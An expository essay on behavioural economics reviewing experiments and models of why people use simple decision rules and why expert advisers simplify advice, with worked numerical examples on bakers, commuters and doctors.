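Complexity could affect choices between gambles in two ways. People might keep trying to find the better option but make more mistakes, or they might give up and use a simpler rule.

Studying this requires a measure of how hard two gambles are to compare. Benjamin Enke and Cassidy Shubatt, whose work Oprea cites, built an index from features that predict when people misjudge expected payoffs. The most important feature is how much the two gambles differ beyond the difference in their expected payoffs. For the simple gambles below, it is the average of the gap between the worse halves of their outcomes and the gap between the better halves, minus the difference in expected payoffs.

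| First option | Second option | Difference in expected payoff | Average gap | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $20 | 50% chance of $18 | $1 | $1 | $0 |
| 50% chance of $20 | $9 for certain | $1 | $10 | $9 |

The first option is worth $1 more on average in both rows. In the first row it is obviously better, because it pays at least as much as the other option whatever happens. In the second row it pays $9 less in the bad half and $11 more in the good half, so a person has to weigh the $9 against the $11.

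Enke and Shubatt applied their index to about a million decisions in 11,000 choice problems. Choices were much noisier in the more complex problems, and complexity accounted for more of the errors than the closeness of the two options in value did. Such noise can be mistaken for a preference. Suppose a woman who doesn't mind risk wrongly takes the certain $9 in a third of problems like the one in the second row. A researcher who doesn't allow for errors will conclude that she is somewhat averse to risk.

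Georgalos and Nabil (2025), in *Testing models of complexity aversion*, found signs that people change which decision rule they use. They reanalysed choices between lotteries, counting a lottery as more complex if it had more possible prizes. A "toolbox" model, in which people draw on a set of shortcuts, best explained the choices of most participants. It did better than models in which people weigh every prize and then mark a lottery down for being complex.

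A random-rule model from 2026 combines the two ideas. A person has several rules and uses one of them at random each time she chooses. Some are attentive, such as weighing every prize by its probability, and others ignore part of the problem, such as taking the option with the better worst prize. As the trade-off gets harder, she uses the inattentive rules more often. If w is the probability that she uses an attentive rule, which always finds the better option, and q is the probability that an inattentive rule happens to pick it too, then

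probability of choosing the better option = w + (1 − w)q.

If her only inattentive rule in the second row of the table is to choose the option with the better worst prize, she always picks the certain $9 when she uses it, so q is 0. When w falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the share of the time she chooses the better option falls from 90 to 30 percent. Simple noise can't push her below 50 percent, because someone who guesses is right half the time. But if she has a second rule, choosing the option with the better best prize, and uses both equally often, q is 0.5 and the same fall in w lowers her success rate only from 95 to 65 percent. A researcher who saw only those figures would think she was just making more mistakes.

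The noise Enke and Shubatt describe could therefore come partly from people using shortcuts that point in different directions. Changing something a shortcut ignores could test this. If the $20 prize becomes $24, someone trying to weigh the whole gamble should choose the gamble more often, while someone who looks only at the worst prize will still take the $9.

Arrieta and Nielsen's finding that choices became easier to describe as lotteries gained more prizes also suggests that complexity does more than add noise.

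## Other reasons why people use simple rules

People might use simple rules even if complex ones took no effort to follow. A simple rule can predict better than a complex one, or it may have worked better on the few occasions a person remembers. It may be the only rule she has found, or she may like having a rule. Each of these explanations can be tested against complexity costs, because each leads to at least one prediction that complexity costs don't.

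### Simple rules that predict better

Suppose a baker wants to predict how many loaves she will sell each day. Unknown to her, sales average 96 loaves from Monday to Wednesday and 104 from Thursday to Saturday, with a standard deviation of 10 around each average. She could use a simple rule, which predicts the average of all past days, or a complex rule, which predicts the average of past sales on the same day of the week.

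The simple rule has a bias. It leads her to expect about 100 loaves every day, which is 4 too many or 4 too few. The complex rule has no bias, but each of its averages uses only a sixth of the records, so a few unusual days can throw it off. Statisticians call this sensitivity to chance variance. For either rule,

expected squared error = bias² + variance + 100,

where the 100 is the daily variation that no rule can predict. After n weeks, the variance is 100/n for the complex rule and 100/(6n) for the simple one. The table leaves out the 100 they have in common.

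| Weeks of records | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 + 8.3 = 24.3 | 50 |
| 5 | 16 + 3.3 = 19.3 | 20 |
| 20 | 16 + 0.8 = 16.8 | 5 |

For the first five weeks, the simple rule predicts better, even if a computer works out all the averages for her. She could easily miss this, because the complex rule always fits the past better. After two weeks, the complex rule's average squared error is about 50 on the days already in her records, compared with 108 for the simple rule. On future days, its error is 150, compared with 124 for the simple rule.

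The psychologists Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that results like this are common, and that using less information, computation and time can make people's judgements more accurate. They call these "less-is-more" effects. In *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2012), they reject the traditional view that simple rules give up accuracy to save effort.

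Their best-known example is the rule "take-the-best". To guess which of two schools has more dropouts, a person looks first at the most reliable clue, such as attendance. If the schools differ on it, she decides on that basis and ignores everything else. If not, she goes to the next clue. The teaching website Exploring Economics describes a comparison with regression, a statistical method that gives every clue a weight. Regression fitted the existing data better, but take-the-best predicted correctly more often. A still simpler rule, which used the clues in random order, did poorly.

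Take-the-best depends on knowing which clue to look at first, but people may not need much experience to learn that. In *Learning From Small Samples*, Simsek and Buckmann (2015) studied simple rules of this kind on 63 data sets and found that a few examples were enough for substantial progress.

One reply is that these comparisons use the wrong complex rule. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued in 2018 that if computation takes no effort, throwing information away is never best, because one can give it a small weight instead. The baker could put a quarter of the weight on the average for that day of the week and three-quarters on the overall average. After two weeks, her error would be 19.9 instead of 24.3. But this rule is more complicated than either of the others, and she needs some idea of how much the days really differ to choose the weight.

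Another reply is that a rule can predict well even if most people don't use it. In 2011 Benjamin Hilbig and Tobias Richter reanalysed data that Gigerenzer and Brighton had used and concluded that the latter's simple rules don't describe how most people make such judgements.

If people choose a simple rule for its accuracy, they should keep it when a computer does the work for them, and drop it once they have enough data. Many of Banovetz and Oprea's participants instead dropped their simple rule when the computer kept track of the past, and played the more profitable way. Accuracy can't explain this, because the instructions gave the odds and participants had nothing to estimate. It is a much better explanation for simple rules used to forecast from incomplete records than for rules whose payoffs people already know.

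### Relying on a few past experiences

A person who learns from experience may also prefer whichever rule usually does better, even if it does worse on average. Suppose a commuter can either take the main road every day or switch to a back road on match days. The second rule is more complex. The table shows two versions of her town.

| Back road on match days | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Nine times in ten | 1 minute slower | 1 minute faster |
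| One time in ten | 20 minutes faster | 20 minutes slower |
| On average | 1.1 minutes faster | 1.1 minutes slower |
| Better rule on average | Complex | Simple |
| Rule that five remembered match days favour, 59% of the time | Simple | Complex |

Suppose an app tells her afterwards how long both roads took, and she decides by recalling five random match days. The chance that none of them includes the rare event is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. In that case she chooses the simple rule in Town A and the complex rule in Town B, and she is wrong in both towns. With 100 match days, she would be wrong only about 2 percent of the time.

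Bonder, Erev and colleagues (2023), in *The common origin of both oversimplified and overly complex decision rules*, tested this with 325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants had three yes-or-no clues to help them choose between the status quo and a risky alternative. They used uninformative clues when doing so gave better results in most cases, even though a simpler rule was best on average. They also ignored two informative clues when that gave better results in most cases.

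In one version, Bonder and colleagues described the clues as recommendations from three experts. This made people more likely to go with the majority, even when they should have listened to only one expert. But they still behaved as though they were relying on a few past experiences.

Researchers disagree about whether people rely on small samples. *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* (Erev, Cohen and Yakobi, 2022) describes two lines of evidence. Studies of overall choice rates, including competitions to predict people's choices, support the idea. Studies of individual decisions suggest instead that a sizeable minority of people react strongly to what has just happened.

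Relying on small samples could be a way to save effort, since recalling five match days is easier than recalling fifty. But *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning* explores a more demanding process, in which people look for regularities in their surroundings. A commuter who wants to know about rainy match days in December may search her whole memory and still find only three. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* makes the related suggestion that people try to work out what kind of situation they are in and, when that is difficult, behave as if they had picked a few past experiences at random.

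A dislike of complexity can only push people towards simpler rules, whereas small samples can push them towards simpler or more complex ones. An experimenter could separate the two effects by keeping the rules and their average payoffs the same and changing only how often each rule does better, as between Town A and Town B. Bonder and colleagues' participants erred in both directions, so a dislike of complexity can't fully explain their errors.

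But small samples don't easily explain Banovetz and Oprea's results. In their game, trying the other arm turned out well about as often as badly, so a few remembered games wouldn't consistently favour staying with the same arm. The payoffs were also the same whether or not the computer kept track.

### Complex rules that people never find

People can also follow a simple rule because they haven't worked out that a better one exists. In *On the complexity of forming mental models*, Kendall and Oprea (2024) measured how hard it is to find a rule by observing its results.

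In each of eight tasks, the participant saw a sequence of 12 input letters, each an a or a b. After each input, the computer showed an x or a y according to a hidden rule. She knew only that the rule wasn't random and that it might or might not depend on the inputs. She then saw 12 more inputs and predicted the computer's response to each, earning $0.35 per correct answer. She got no feedback until the task was over. Finally, she described the rule in words, and could earn money if another person used her description to make correct predictions.

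Kendall and Oprea ran the experiment on Prolific in June 2021. They counted a participant as having found the rule if she got at least 11 of the 12 predictions right. The table shows seven of the eight rules, for the 99 people whose examples fitted only one rule with two or three states.

| Hidden rule | States | Found it | Described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate between x and y, whatever the input | 2 | 76% | 69% |
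| Repeat a fixed three-letter pattern, whatever the input | 3 | 73% | 56% |
| y after an a, x after a b | 2 | 64% | 56% |
| x after a b, change letter after an a | 2 | 35% | 20% |
| Change letter after an a, keep the same letter after a b | 2 | 22% | 19% |
| y after two b's in a row, otherwise x | 3 | 22% | 15% |
| Keep the same letter after an a, move one step through the pattern y, x, x after a b | 3 | 5% | 2% |

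On average, people found the rule 41 percent of the time. Their success rate was 17 percentage points lower for rules with three states than for rules with two, but it varied far more between rules of the same size.

Kendall and Oprea compared 14 measures of complexity. The two that best predicted success reflect how much information a person needs to use the rule. Applying "y after an a, x after a b" requires only the latest input, so there are two cases. Applying "change letter after an a, keep the same letter after a b" also requires the previous output, which makes four cases. The comparison covered only eight rules, so the exact ranking of the measures is less certain than the finding that the number of states predicts success poorly.

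The same two rules, with different letters, appeared in Oprea's letter-typing experiment, where people would on average give up the same amount to avoid following either one. When people had to find the rules for themselves, they succeeded almost three times as often with the first as with the second. The two experiments drew participants from different groups, but the difficulty of finding a rule can clearly differ a great deal from the burden of following it.

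Giving up early doesn't fully explain why people failed to find the harder rules. They spent a median of 103 seconds predicting the results of the hardest rule and 39 seconds on the easiest. Some also found rules they couldn't explain. One participant who had predicted a sequence successfully wrote to the person who would need the description, "I'm sorry, you're on your own with this one."

Another 101 people saw examples that fitted several rules. When Kendall and Oprea could tell which rule someone had settled on, it was the simplest available more than two-thirds of the time, by the two measures of simplicity that best predicted success. Random choice would have done this less than a third of the time. A person could therefore end up with a simple rule just because it was the first to fit what she had seen, and keep it until something contradicted it.

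Telling people about the better rule should show whether they had failed to find it or find it too tiresome to use. Those who hadn't found it will start to use it, while those who find it tiresome will carry on as before. Banovetz and Oprea's participants who lost the helpful display halfway through showed signs of both.

### Wrong rules that look right

Some better rules are no harder to follow than the ones people use. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host then opens one of the other doors, always one without the prize, and asks whether she wants to switch to the remaining door.

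Most people see two closed doors, conclude that the odds are even, and stay with their first choice. That choice is right only one time in three. Otherwise, the host has to leave the prize behind the other closed door, so switching wins two times in three. "Always switch" and "always stay" each take one state, since the contestant has nothing to keep track of, so complexity can't explain why people choose the worse rule.

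The effort of finding the answer might still matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, because people who think hard about the Monty Hall puzzle also get it wrong. In another well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to say how much the ball costs. Many say 10 cents. The right answer is 5 cents, and a quick check would rule out 10, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Someone willing to make a little more effort has a good chance of correcting that mistake, but in the Monty Hall puzzle more effort may just produce more arguments for even odds.

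If people choose simple rules because they misunderstand the problem, a convincing explanation should change their choice even if no rule becomes easier to carry out, and removing the memory burden should make no difference.

### Wanting to have a rule

People may also like choosing by a rule for its own sake. In *Identifying Rule-Based Rationality*, Halevy and Mayraz (2022) studied this by asking 324 people to divide a budget among companies with different share prices. Each company was equally likely to "win", and only shares in the winner paid out. Participants made ten decisions one by one. For another ten, they designed a rule that a computer applied, such as spending the same amount on every company or buying only the cheapest shares. They then chose which method to use for the last ten.

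Two-thirds of participants chose to use a rule, although it gave them less freedom. If they wanted to save effort, more of them should have chosen a rule when there were more companies, because individual decisions became harder while designing a rule took about as long.

| Companies | Made consistent individual choices | Chose a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 68% |
| 3 | 58% | 64% |
| 6 | 50% | 70% |

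Going from two companies to six increased the median time for ten individual decisions from 2 minutes 15 seconds to 3 minutes 5 seconds, but hardly changed the share of people who chose a rule. Lower stakes made no difference either, nor did having to design a new rule instead of reusing the old one. People who chose a rule didn't rush through an optional survey at the end, though we might expect them to if they had wanted to leave early.

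Halevy and Mayraz conclude that many people have no complete ranking of possible investments. These people adopt a reasonable rule because they have no definite best answer to find, so thinking more carefully wouldn't help. Someone who recommends rules to others might also be thinking of her reputation, but these investors were choosing for themselves.

The evidence against effort as the explanation is good but not conclusive. Using a rule was quicker in every version, so effort could explain part of its overall popularity. With only about 110 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a rise of ten percentage points in the share of people choosing a rule between the versions with two companies and six. Familiarity mattered too, since 79 percent of the Mechanical Turk workers chose a rule but only 49 percent of the students, and people who said they could use the rule screen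 well were much more likely to choose it. The screen offered only fairly simple rules, so people's choices show that they wanted a rule but don't show whether they would have preferred a simple one to a complex one.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested more abstract rules by asking 110 people, mostly Ohio State University students, whether they wanted each of six principles of rational choice to make decisions for them. Under transitivity, for example, someone who chooses A over B and B over C automatically gets A rather than C. On average, about 85 percent accepted each principle, but only about 10 percent accepted rules that did the opposite, such as giving that person C rather than A. A wish to avoid making decisions would have made both kinds of rule attractive.

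Accepting a principle didn't make people more likely to follow it when they chose between gambles. When Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out conflicts between people's choices and the principles they had accepted, people changed their choices to fit the principle in 47 percent of cases and gave up the principle in 13 percent. In most of the others, they left the conflict as it was.

Later studies suggest this finding is less general. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and confirmed that people preferred all six principles to their opposites. But people were clearly more willing to revise their gambles to fit the principle than to fit its opposite in only two of the six cases. One was transitivity, and the other was the principle that someone who chooses A from A, B and C should also choose A from just A and B. Bayle and colleagues confirmed the result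 for this second principle in a new experiment with 451 people, though the effects were smaller.

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) left out the opposite rules, whose presence might have made the sensible ones look better. It also used gambles in which a person might have a reason to break the principle, such as avoiding regret. The share of people who accepted a principle now ranged from about 40 to over 80 percent. Of the violations that the researchers could clearly interpret, roughly 70 percent were intentional and 30 percent were mistakes.

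People evidently value some rules, but their support depends on the rule and on whether they see a good reason for an exception. These rules are also about consistency, and following them isn't necessarily simple. To show that someone values a simple rule for its own sake, an experimenter would have to offer her a choice between the rule and better individual decisions that took no effort. Someone who only wanted to save effort would give up the rule.

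### Two ways for a simple rule to be rational

Economists and psychologists often call it rational to use simple rules, but they can mean quite different things by this. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call the study of how people make the best use of limited time and computing power "resource-rational analysis". On this view, a simple rule can be rational even if a complex one would earn more, as with the shop manager's fixed markup. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* also starts from the idea that people lack the time and computing power to work out the average result of every option. It adds that psychologists have discovered people's shortcuts slowly, through luck and ingenuity. If researchers could work out the best shortcut from known costs, they could make a prediction before observing any choices.

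Gigerenzer and his colleagues use the term "ecological rationality" for a good match between a rule and the situation where a person uses it. Todd and Gigerenzer's *Environments That Make Us Smart* describes how simple rules can produce accurate decisions by exploiting the way information is structured. In the cases most relevant here, the simple rule would work better than a more complex one even if thinking took no effort.

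If researchers can assume any environment, they can usually find one that suits the rule, so ecological rationality can be made to explain almost any rule, as can a complexity cost that nobody has measured. To test ecological rationality, researchers need to specify the environment before they see which rule people use.

The baker's choice can be rational in either sense, depending on how much data she has. After two weeks, the overall average predicts better, so she should keep using it even if a spreadsheet could calculate the separate averages for her. After twenty weeks, separate averages predict better, and only the trouble of keeping them can justify the simple rule. If she has the spreadsheet by then and still uses the overall average, neither reason justifies her choice. She may not have noticed that sales depend on the day of the week, or she may just like her rule.

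## Why advisers give simple rules

Most of the people described so far chose rules for themselves. But for many everyday rules, someone else, such as a doctor, a financial adviser or a public health agency, decides how much detail to include. The doctor in the rash example could tell every patient to come back, or only those whose rash spreads.

### Sparing the listener

The obvious reason for a doctor to say just "come back" is that it is easier for the patient. She doesn't have to examine her arm every evening, and she can't misunderstand a condition she isn't given. A doctor who cares only about her would include the condition if the improvement in her decisions outweighed the extra effort for her.

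A doctor's mistakes can be reason enough to give her the simple rule. Suppose 60 percent of patients with the rash need treatment, half of all rashes spread, σ is 0.2 and the doctor has an even chance of being competent. The simple rule is right 60 percent of the time. The complex rule is right 70 percent of the time if she reads the rash perfectly, but only 60 percent if she misreads it one time in four. If she misreads it more often than that, the simple rule is better even if reading the rash takes no effort.

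Davies objects that one can justify leaving out any amount of detail by making a suitable assumption about the listener's burden. Measuring the burden would answer this objection, as it would for the shop manager and her markup. But the doctor may not know how tiresome his patients find checking, so a researcher would also have to ask him how tiresome he thinks they find it.

The doctor could also give the simple rule and add the condition as an option: "Come back in a week, but if you want to avoid the trip, check whether it has spread." A patient who finds checking tiresome can ignore the second half. So a wish to spare her explains why he leaves out the condition only if hearing it is itself a burden, or if he expects her to choose badly. About a quarter of the choices made by Gill and Qiao's students were too ambitious, which gives him some reason to expect that.

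### An adviser with a reputation to lose

Davies asks whether an adviser would simplify even if the listener had no cognitive costs. As before, half of all patients need treatment, and the patient believes there is a probability π that the doctor is competent. The doctor doesn't know whether he is competent either, and both want the patient to make the right decision. She doesn't know which signs might matter until he names one. She can then check whether the sign is plausible, but not whether he is right about it.

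Davies had the early COVID-19 pandemic in mind. The science was unsettled, so even good advice could turn out wrong, and the public couldn't blame officials for leaving out conditions that nobody else knew about.

If the doctor gives the simple rule, it is right half the time whether or not he is competent, so the patient learns nothing about him from the outcome. If he gives the complex rule, a right outcome is a good sign and a wrong one is a bad sign. By Bayes' rule, her belief that he is competent becomes

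(1 + 4σ)π / (1 + 4σπ) after a right outcome, and

(1 − 4σ)π / (1 − 4σπ) after a wrong one.

The doctor's payoff is 1 if she makes the right decision, plus ψ, which is the value to him of her final belief. He gives the complex rule if

2σπ ≥ ψ(π) − E[ψ(posterior)],

where "posterior" is her belief after the outcome and E is the average over outcomes. The left side is the gain in accuracy, and the right side is what he expects to lose in reputation.

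Suppose σ is 0.2, π is 0.25 and ψ = w√π, where w is the value of being known for certain to be competent.

| | Probability | Her belief | Value to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 100% | 0.25 | 0.5w |
| Complex rule, right outcome | 60% | 0.375 | 0.612w |
| Complex rule, wrong outcome | 40% | 0.0625 | 0.25w |

Under the complex rule, her belief still averages 0.25, so he doesn't expect to look less competent. But a wrong outcome lowers the value of his reputation by 0.25w, while a right one raises it by only 0.112w. On average his reputation is worth 0.467w instead of 0.5w, or about 0.033w less. The complex rule makes her right 10 percentage points more often, which is worth 0.1 to him, so he gives it only if w is below about 3.07.

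This result depends on the shape of ψ. With the square root, he loses more from a fall in her belief than he gains from an equal rise. If equal rises in her belief were always worth the same to him, or later ones were worth more, he would always give the complex rule.

A doctor's reputation could plausibly be worth three right decisions to him. Davies calculates that if he will give advice on ten more occasions and values each one 5 percent less than the one before, those future decisions are worth about 7.6 times as much to him as today's. The threshold also depends on how much the patient trusts him, and would rise to about 8.6 if she thought he had an even chance of being competent. In this example, a patient who doubts her doctor is therefore more likely to get the simple rule.

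Davies's objection to the sparing account also applies to his own. With a ψ of this shape, a large enough w can justify leaving out any condition that isn't certain to be right. Someone who explains simple advice by reputation therefore has to measure what the reputation is worth, just as someone who explains it by effort has to measure the effort.

### How the listener's mistakes change the advice

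If the patient misreads the rash with probability ε, the complex rule improves her decisions less, but the outcome is also weaker evidence about the doctor. Misreading one time in four has the same effect as halving σ to 0.1. The gain in accuracy falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the loss of reputation falls from about 0.033w to 0.006w, so the doctor gives the complex rule if w is below about 8.3. If w is 5, he gives it to a patient who misreads the rash this often but not to one who never misreads it.

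Davies notes that mistakes can have this effect. His formulas also imply the stronger result that, when half of all patients need treatment, the doctor's mistakes can never make her switch from the complex rule to the simple one. The accuracy gain shrinks in proportion to 1 − 2ε, and the loss of reputation shrinks at least as fast. Mistakes can favour the simple rule only if that rule is right more than half the time, as it is when 60 percent of patients need treatment.

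A patient might therefore do better by being less attentive. If she chooses ε by thinking only about the decision in front of her, she looks more closely when she has more at stake, and this can lead the doctor to give the simple rule. When w is 5, a patient who reads perfectly gets the simple rule and is right half the time, while one who misreads 13 percent of the time gets the complex rule and is right about 57 percent of the time. The less attentive patient also learns something about the doctor, which Davies points out is useful if she will face a more important decision later.

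Once she has the complex rule, she will want to look carefully. The doctor knows this, so he wouldn't find a promise to be careless very convincing. He would have more reason to believe she will misread the rash if it is on her back, where it is hard to see.

All this assumes that the patient knows how often she makes mistakes. Guembel and Rossetto (2009), in *Reputational Cheap Talk with Misunderstanding*, studied an expert who knows how likely a listener is to misunderstand him, while the listener does not. The listener judges him by the average risk of misunderstanding among the topics he chooses to speak about. If a topic is riskier than that average, he gets more blame than he deserves, so he avoids it. This lowers the average, so the next-riskiest topic is now above it, and he avoids that too. In the end he speaks only when the risk is as low as it can be.

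The same thing happens in the rash example if the patient misreads one time in four but believes she reads perfectly. She blames the doctor for her own mistakes, and on average her belief in him falls from 0.25 to 0.23.

| How the patient reads the rash | The doctor gives the complex rule if w is below |
|---|---|
| Perfectly | 3.07 |
| Misreads one time in four, and both know it | 8.3 |
| Misreads one time in four, but only he knows it | 0.99 |

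Guembel and Rossetto find that when an adviser must give everyone the same advice, the audience member who sets the strictest limit determines what he says. They connect this with a US regulation of October 2000 that banned companies from giving important information only to selected analysts and investors. In two surveys, 57 and 72 percent of the analysts who responded felt that companies had disclosed less of substance since the change. The cost of raising capital also rose for smaller firms and for those with complex information to communicate. These findings fit the theory, but the analysts had just lost their privileged access, so they had reason to complain, and companies may have held back more from fear of lawsuits than of being misunderstood.

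### Wages and replacement

Davies also considers a doctor who earns a wage w only if the patient keeps him, which she does if her belief in his competence reaches a threshold. Any replacement would be competent with the same probability of 0.25, so she sets the threshold there. If he gives the simple rule, her belief stays at 0.25 and he keeps his job for certain. If he gives the complex rule, he keeps it only when the outcome is right, so he chooses the complex rule if

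0.6 × (1 + w) ≥ 0.5 + w,

which means w ≤ 0.25. He puts his job at risk only if it is worth no more to him than a quarter of a right decision.

The patient could lower the wage. If she can't, Davies suggests that she set the threshold so low that the doctor always keeps his job, much like tenure, or so high that he always loses it, much like a one-off consultation. Either way, his advice can't affect whether he keeps the job, so he gives the more accurate rule.

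Davies's formulas allow a simpler remedy, which he doesn't mention. If the patient sets the threshold at 0.3, a doctor who gives the simple rule loses his job, while one who gives the complex rule keeps it if he is right. The doctor will therefore give the complex rule at any wage. The patient loses nothing by replacing a doctor if she has learned nothing about his competence, because the next one is just as likely to be competent. The problem returns if changing doctors is a nuisance, because she will keep hers unless she learns something bad about him.

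### An adviser who knows whether he is competent

A doctor who knows he is competent has less to fear. He expects the complex rule to be right 90 percent of the time, so with the threshold at 0.25 he gives it if 0.9 × (1 + w) ≥ 0.5 + w, which simplifies to w ≤ 4. An incompetent doctor copies him, because different advice would reveal his incompetence.

Davies finds no equilibrium for wages above 4 because he lets the patient's beliefs respond as soon as a doctor changes his plans, before she could have noticed. Economists usually hold her beliefs fixed while they check whether the doctor would gain by changing his plans. On that assumption, an equilibrium exists in which both kinds of doctor give the simple rule, as long as she wouldn't think more highly of a doctor who unexpectedly added a condition. This fits Davies's general conclusion that experts give complex advice only when they have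 little reputation to lose.

### Experts who shade, bluff and persuade

In other models, experts distort their advice for different reasons. In Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), *Reputational cheap talk*, an expert sees private evidence, makes a report, and earns a reputation based on how well the report matches what happens. Suppose everyone thinks there is an 80 percent chance of rain, and a forecaster's own evidence, which is right three times in four, points to a dry day. The chance of rain is still 57 percent, so he forecasts rain to look well informed. He reports his evidence truthfully only if the initial chance of rain was between 25 and 75 percent.

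*Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) finds that when evidence can be weak or strong, an expert can convey at most two messages. He can say which way his evidence points but not how strongly. Nobody can take a finer report at face value, because the expert would adjust it to look better. This could explain why an analyst says only "buy" or "sell", even to a client who could easily follow more complicated advice.

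These experts distort their reports even if they don't mind risks to their reputation, whereas a doctor with the same attitude in Davies's model would always give the complex rule. This is because the patient can check how informative a condition could be, so the doctor can leave it out but can't misstate it.

*I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) models experts who pretend to know more than they do. Some questions are unanswerable, such as how demand would respond to a price change when the available data can't reveal it. Only good experts recognise such questions. But bad experts are also more likely to lack an answer, so admitting ignorance makes an expert look incompetent, and even good experts would rather guess. Checking afterwards whether the question was answerable helps to make experts honest, because a bad expert may then get caught answering one that wasn't. Checking whether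 their predictions come true isn't enough alone.

Davies's doctor does the opposite and hides a condition he could have given. The two results are compatible because silence means different things in the two models. Backus and Little's expert knows whether he is competent, and saying "I don't know" counts against him, whereas Davies's doctor doesn't know, and saying "come back" reveals nothing. Which model fits better may depend on how people interpret conditions. Davies thinks conditions make an expert seem more confident, but a patient could easily take "only if it spreads" as a sign of doubt, and a doctor worried about that would leave it out to sound sure. In *Forecasts as Repeated Cheap Talk from an Expert of Unknown Statistical Bias* (Valsecchi, 2023), an expert who at first cares only about reputation announces more uncertainty than he feels, which is closer to the caution of Davies's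 doctor.

The experts discussed so far have no stake in which option the listener chooses. Experts who do have a stake may want to say more. *The Power of Referential Advice* (Callander, Lambert and Matouschek, 2021) studies experts who add truthful information about the alternatives to their recommendation. A mechanic might recommend an expensive repair and add that the cheaper one rarely lasts a year. The extra fact makes the recommendation more persuasive by putting the customer off the cheaper repair. Callander and colleagues therefore advise a manager to limit a self-interested expert to a bare recommendation, which leaves the expert less room to steer her.

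### What experiments have tested

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested whether people distort their reports to look well informed. The 94 participants played as reporters or evaluators in a game with balls that had a coloured shell and a hidden core. Half the time the shell matched the core, and half the time the shell revealed nothing about the core. A reporter who saw an orange shell could report orange or blue. The evaluator then saw the report and the core, and estimated the probability that the shell had been informative. The reporter earned more when this estimate was higher.

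When 60 percent of cores were blue, a ball with an orange shell still probably had an orange core, so reporters could benefit from honesty. When 80 percent were blue, even a ball with an orange shell probably had a blue core, and reporters did better by saying "blue". With experience, they planned to report honestly 49 percent of the time in the first case and 37 percent in the second. The evaluators had no rule to carry out, so a wish to spare them effort can't explain the difference.

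Reputation evidently affects what people report, but it doesn't explain all the dishonesty. When 60 percent of cores were blue, honesty paid slightly better, yet reporters planned to misreport about half the time. The experiment also doesn't test Davies's explanation. Reporters' pay rose in proportion to the evaluator's estimate, so they had no particular reason to avoid risk, and they couldn't choose between a simple rule and a complex one.

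In Bocconi University's *Why Pundits Can Be Unreliable*, Nunnari recommends judging experts by how accurate they turn out to be, to give them more reason to be honest. In Davies's model, the same policy can lead an expert to give the simple rule, because the rule's outcome doesn't count for or against him. Nunnari's advice therefore works best when an expert can't avoid being judged, or when the listener drops experts who have given her nothing to judge them by.

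### Telling the two motives apart

A doctor who is sparing his patient and one who is protecting himself may both say "come back", but they should respond differently when the situation changes. The table shows how often each should include the condition if half the patients need treatment.

| Change | To spare the patient | To protect his reputation |
|---|---|---|
| An app reads the rash for her | More often | As often or less |
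| She will never learn whether she needed treatment | No change | More often |
| He is about to retire | No change | More often |
| She misreads more rashes, and both know it | Less often | As often or more |
| She misreads more rashes, and only he knows it | Less often | Less often |

The last row shows a problem for anyone running such a test. Advisers who simplify for people who make a lot of mistakes could be protecting either the listener or themselves, so an experimenter would need to tell both advisers and listeners how often listeners make mistakes.

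Doctors near retirement offer a convenient test outside the laboratory, because a reputation is worth less to them but their patients' task is no easier. But they also have more experience and may have different patients, so simply comparing them with younger doctors would prove little. An experimenter could instead pay advisers for each right decision their listeners make, and decide at random whether listeners see the outcome before choosing whom to rehire. For half the listeners in each group, a computer could apply the condition, much as Banovetz and Oprea's display kept track of the past. If advisers include more conditions when the computer helps, they were probably leaving them out to spare the listener effort, and if they include more when the outcome stays hidden, they were probably protecting their reputations.

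## How people use advice when the task or the advice is complex

An adviser may leave out detail because he expects people to follow complicated advice badly. Whether he is right depends on how people respond to harder advice, not on how they respond to a harder task. A patient who can't tell whether her rash has spread may rely on her doctor more because the judgement is hard, but follow his advice less closely if it comes with five conditions.

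### Weight on advice

In the usual experiment, a participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. Her weight on advice is how far she moves towards the adviser, as a share of the distance between them:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a woman looks at a photograph of a man and guesses that he is 40. An adviser says 50, and she changes her answer to 43. Her weight on advice is (43 − 40)/(50 − 40) = 0.3. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it fully.

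Across 129 data sets, the average weight is 0.39. Psychologists call this tendency to favour one's own estimate egocentric discounting. They usually treat it as a mistake, because averaging two independent estimates cancels out some of the errors. The best weight depends on how accurate each person is. If their errors are independent and average out to zero, with variance v₁ for her and v₂ for the adviser, then a weight of w gives her final answer an error variance of

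(1 − w)²v₁ + w²v₂,

which is smallest when w = v₁/(v₁ + v₂).

Suppose her estimate and her adviser's each have a standard deviation of 4 years when the photograph is clear. The best weight on his estimate is then 16/(16 + 16) = 0.5. If the photograph is blurred and both standard deviations double to 8, the best weight is still 0.5. She should give his estimate more weight only if the blur affects her more than him. For example, if he has seen the clear version, the best weight rises to 64/(64 + 16) = 0.8.

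An average weight on advice of 0.4 could mean that everyone moved 40 percent of the way toward the advice, or that four people in ten adopted it and the rest ignored it. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, separated these responses in more than 100,000 answers from 49 studies. Overall, people compromised most often and adopted the advice outright fairly rarely. But responses varied a great deal between studies and between people, and in some studies people ignored the advice more often than they compromised.

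### Harder tasks

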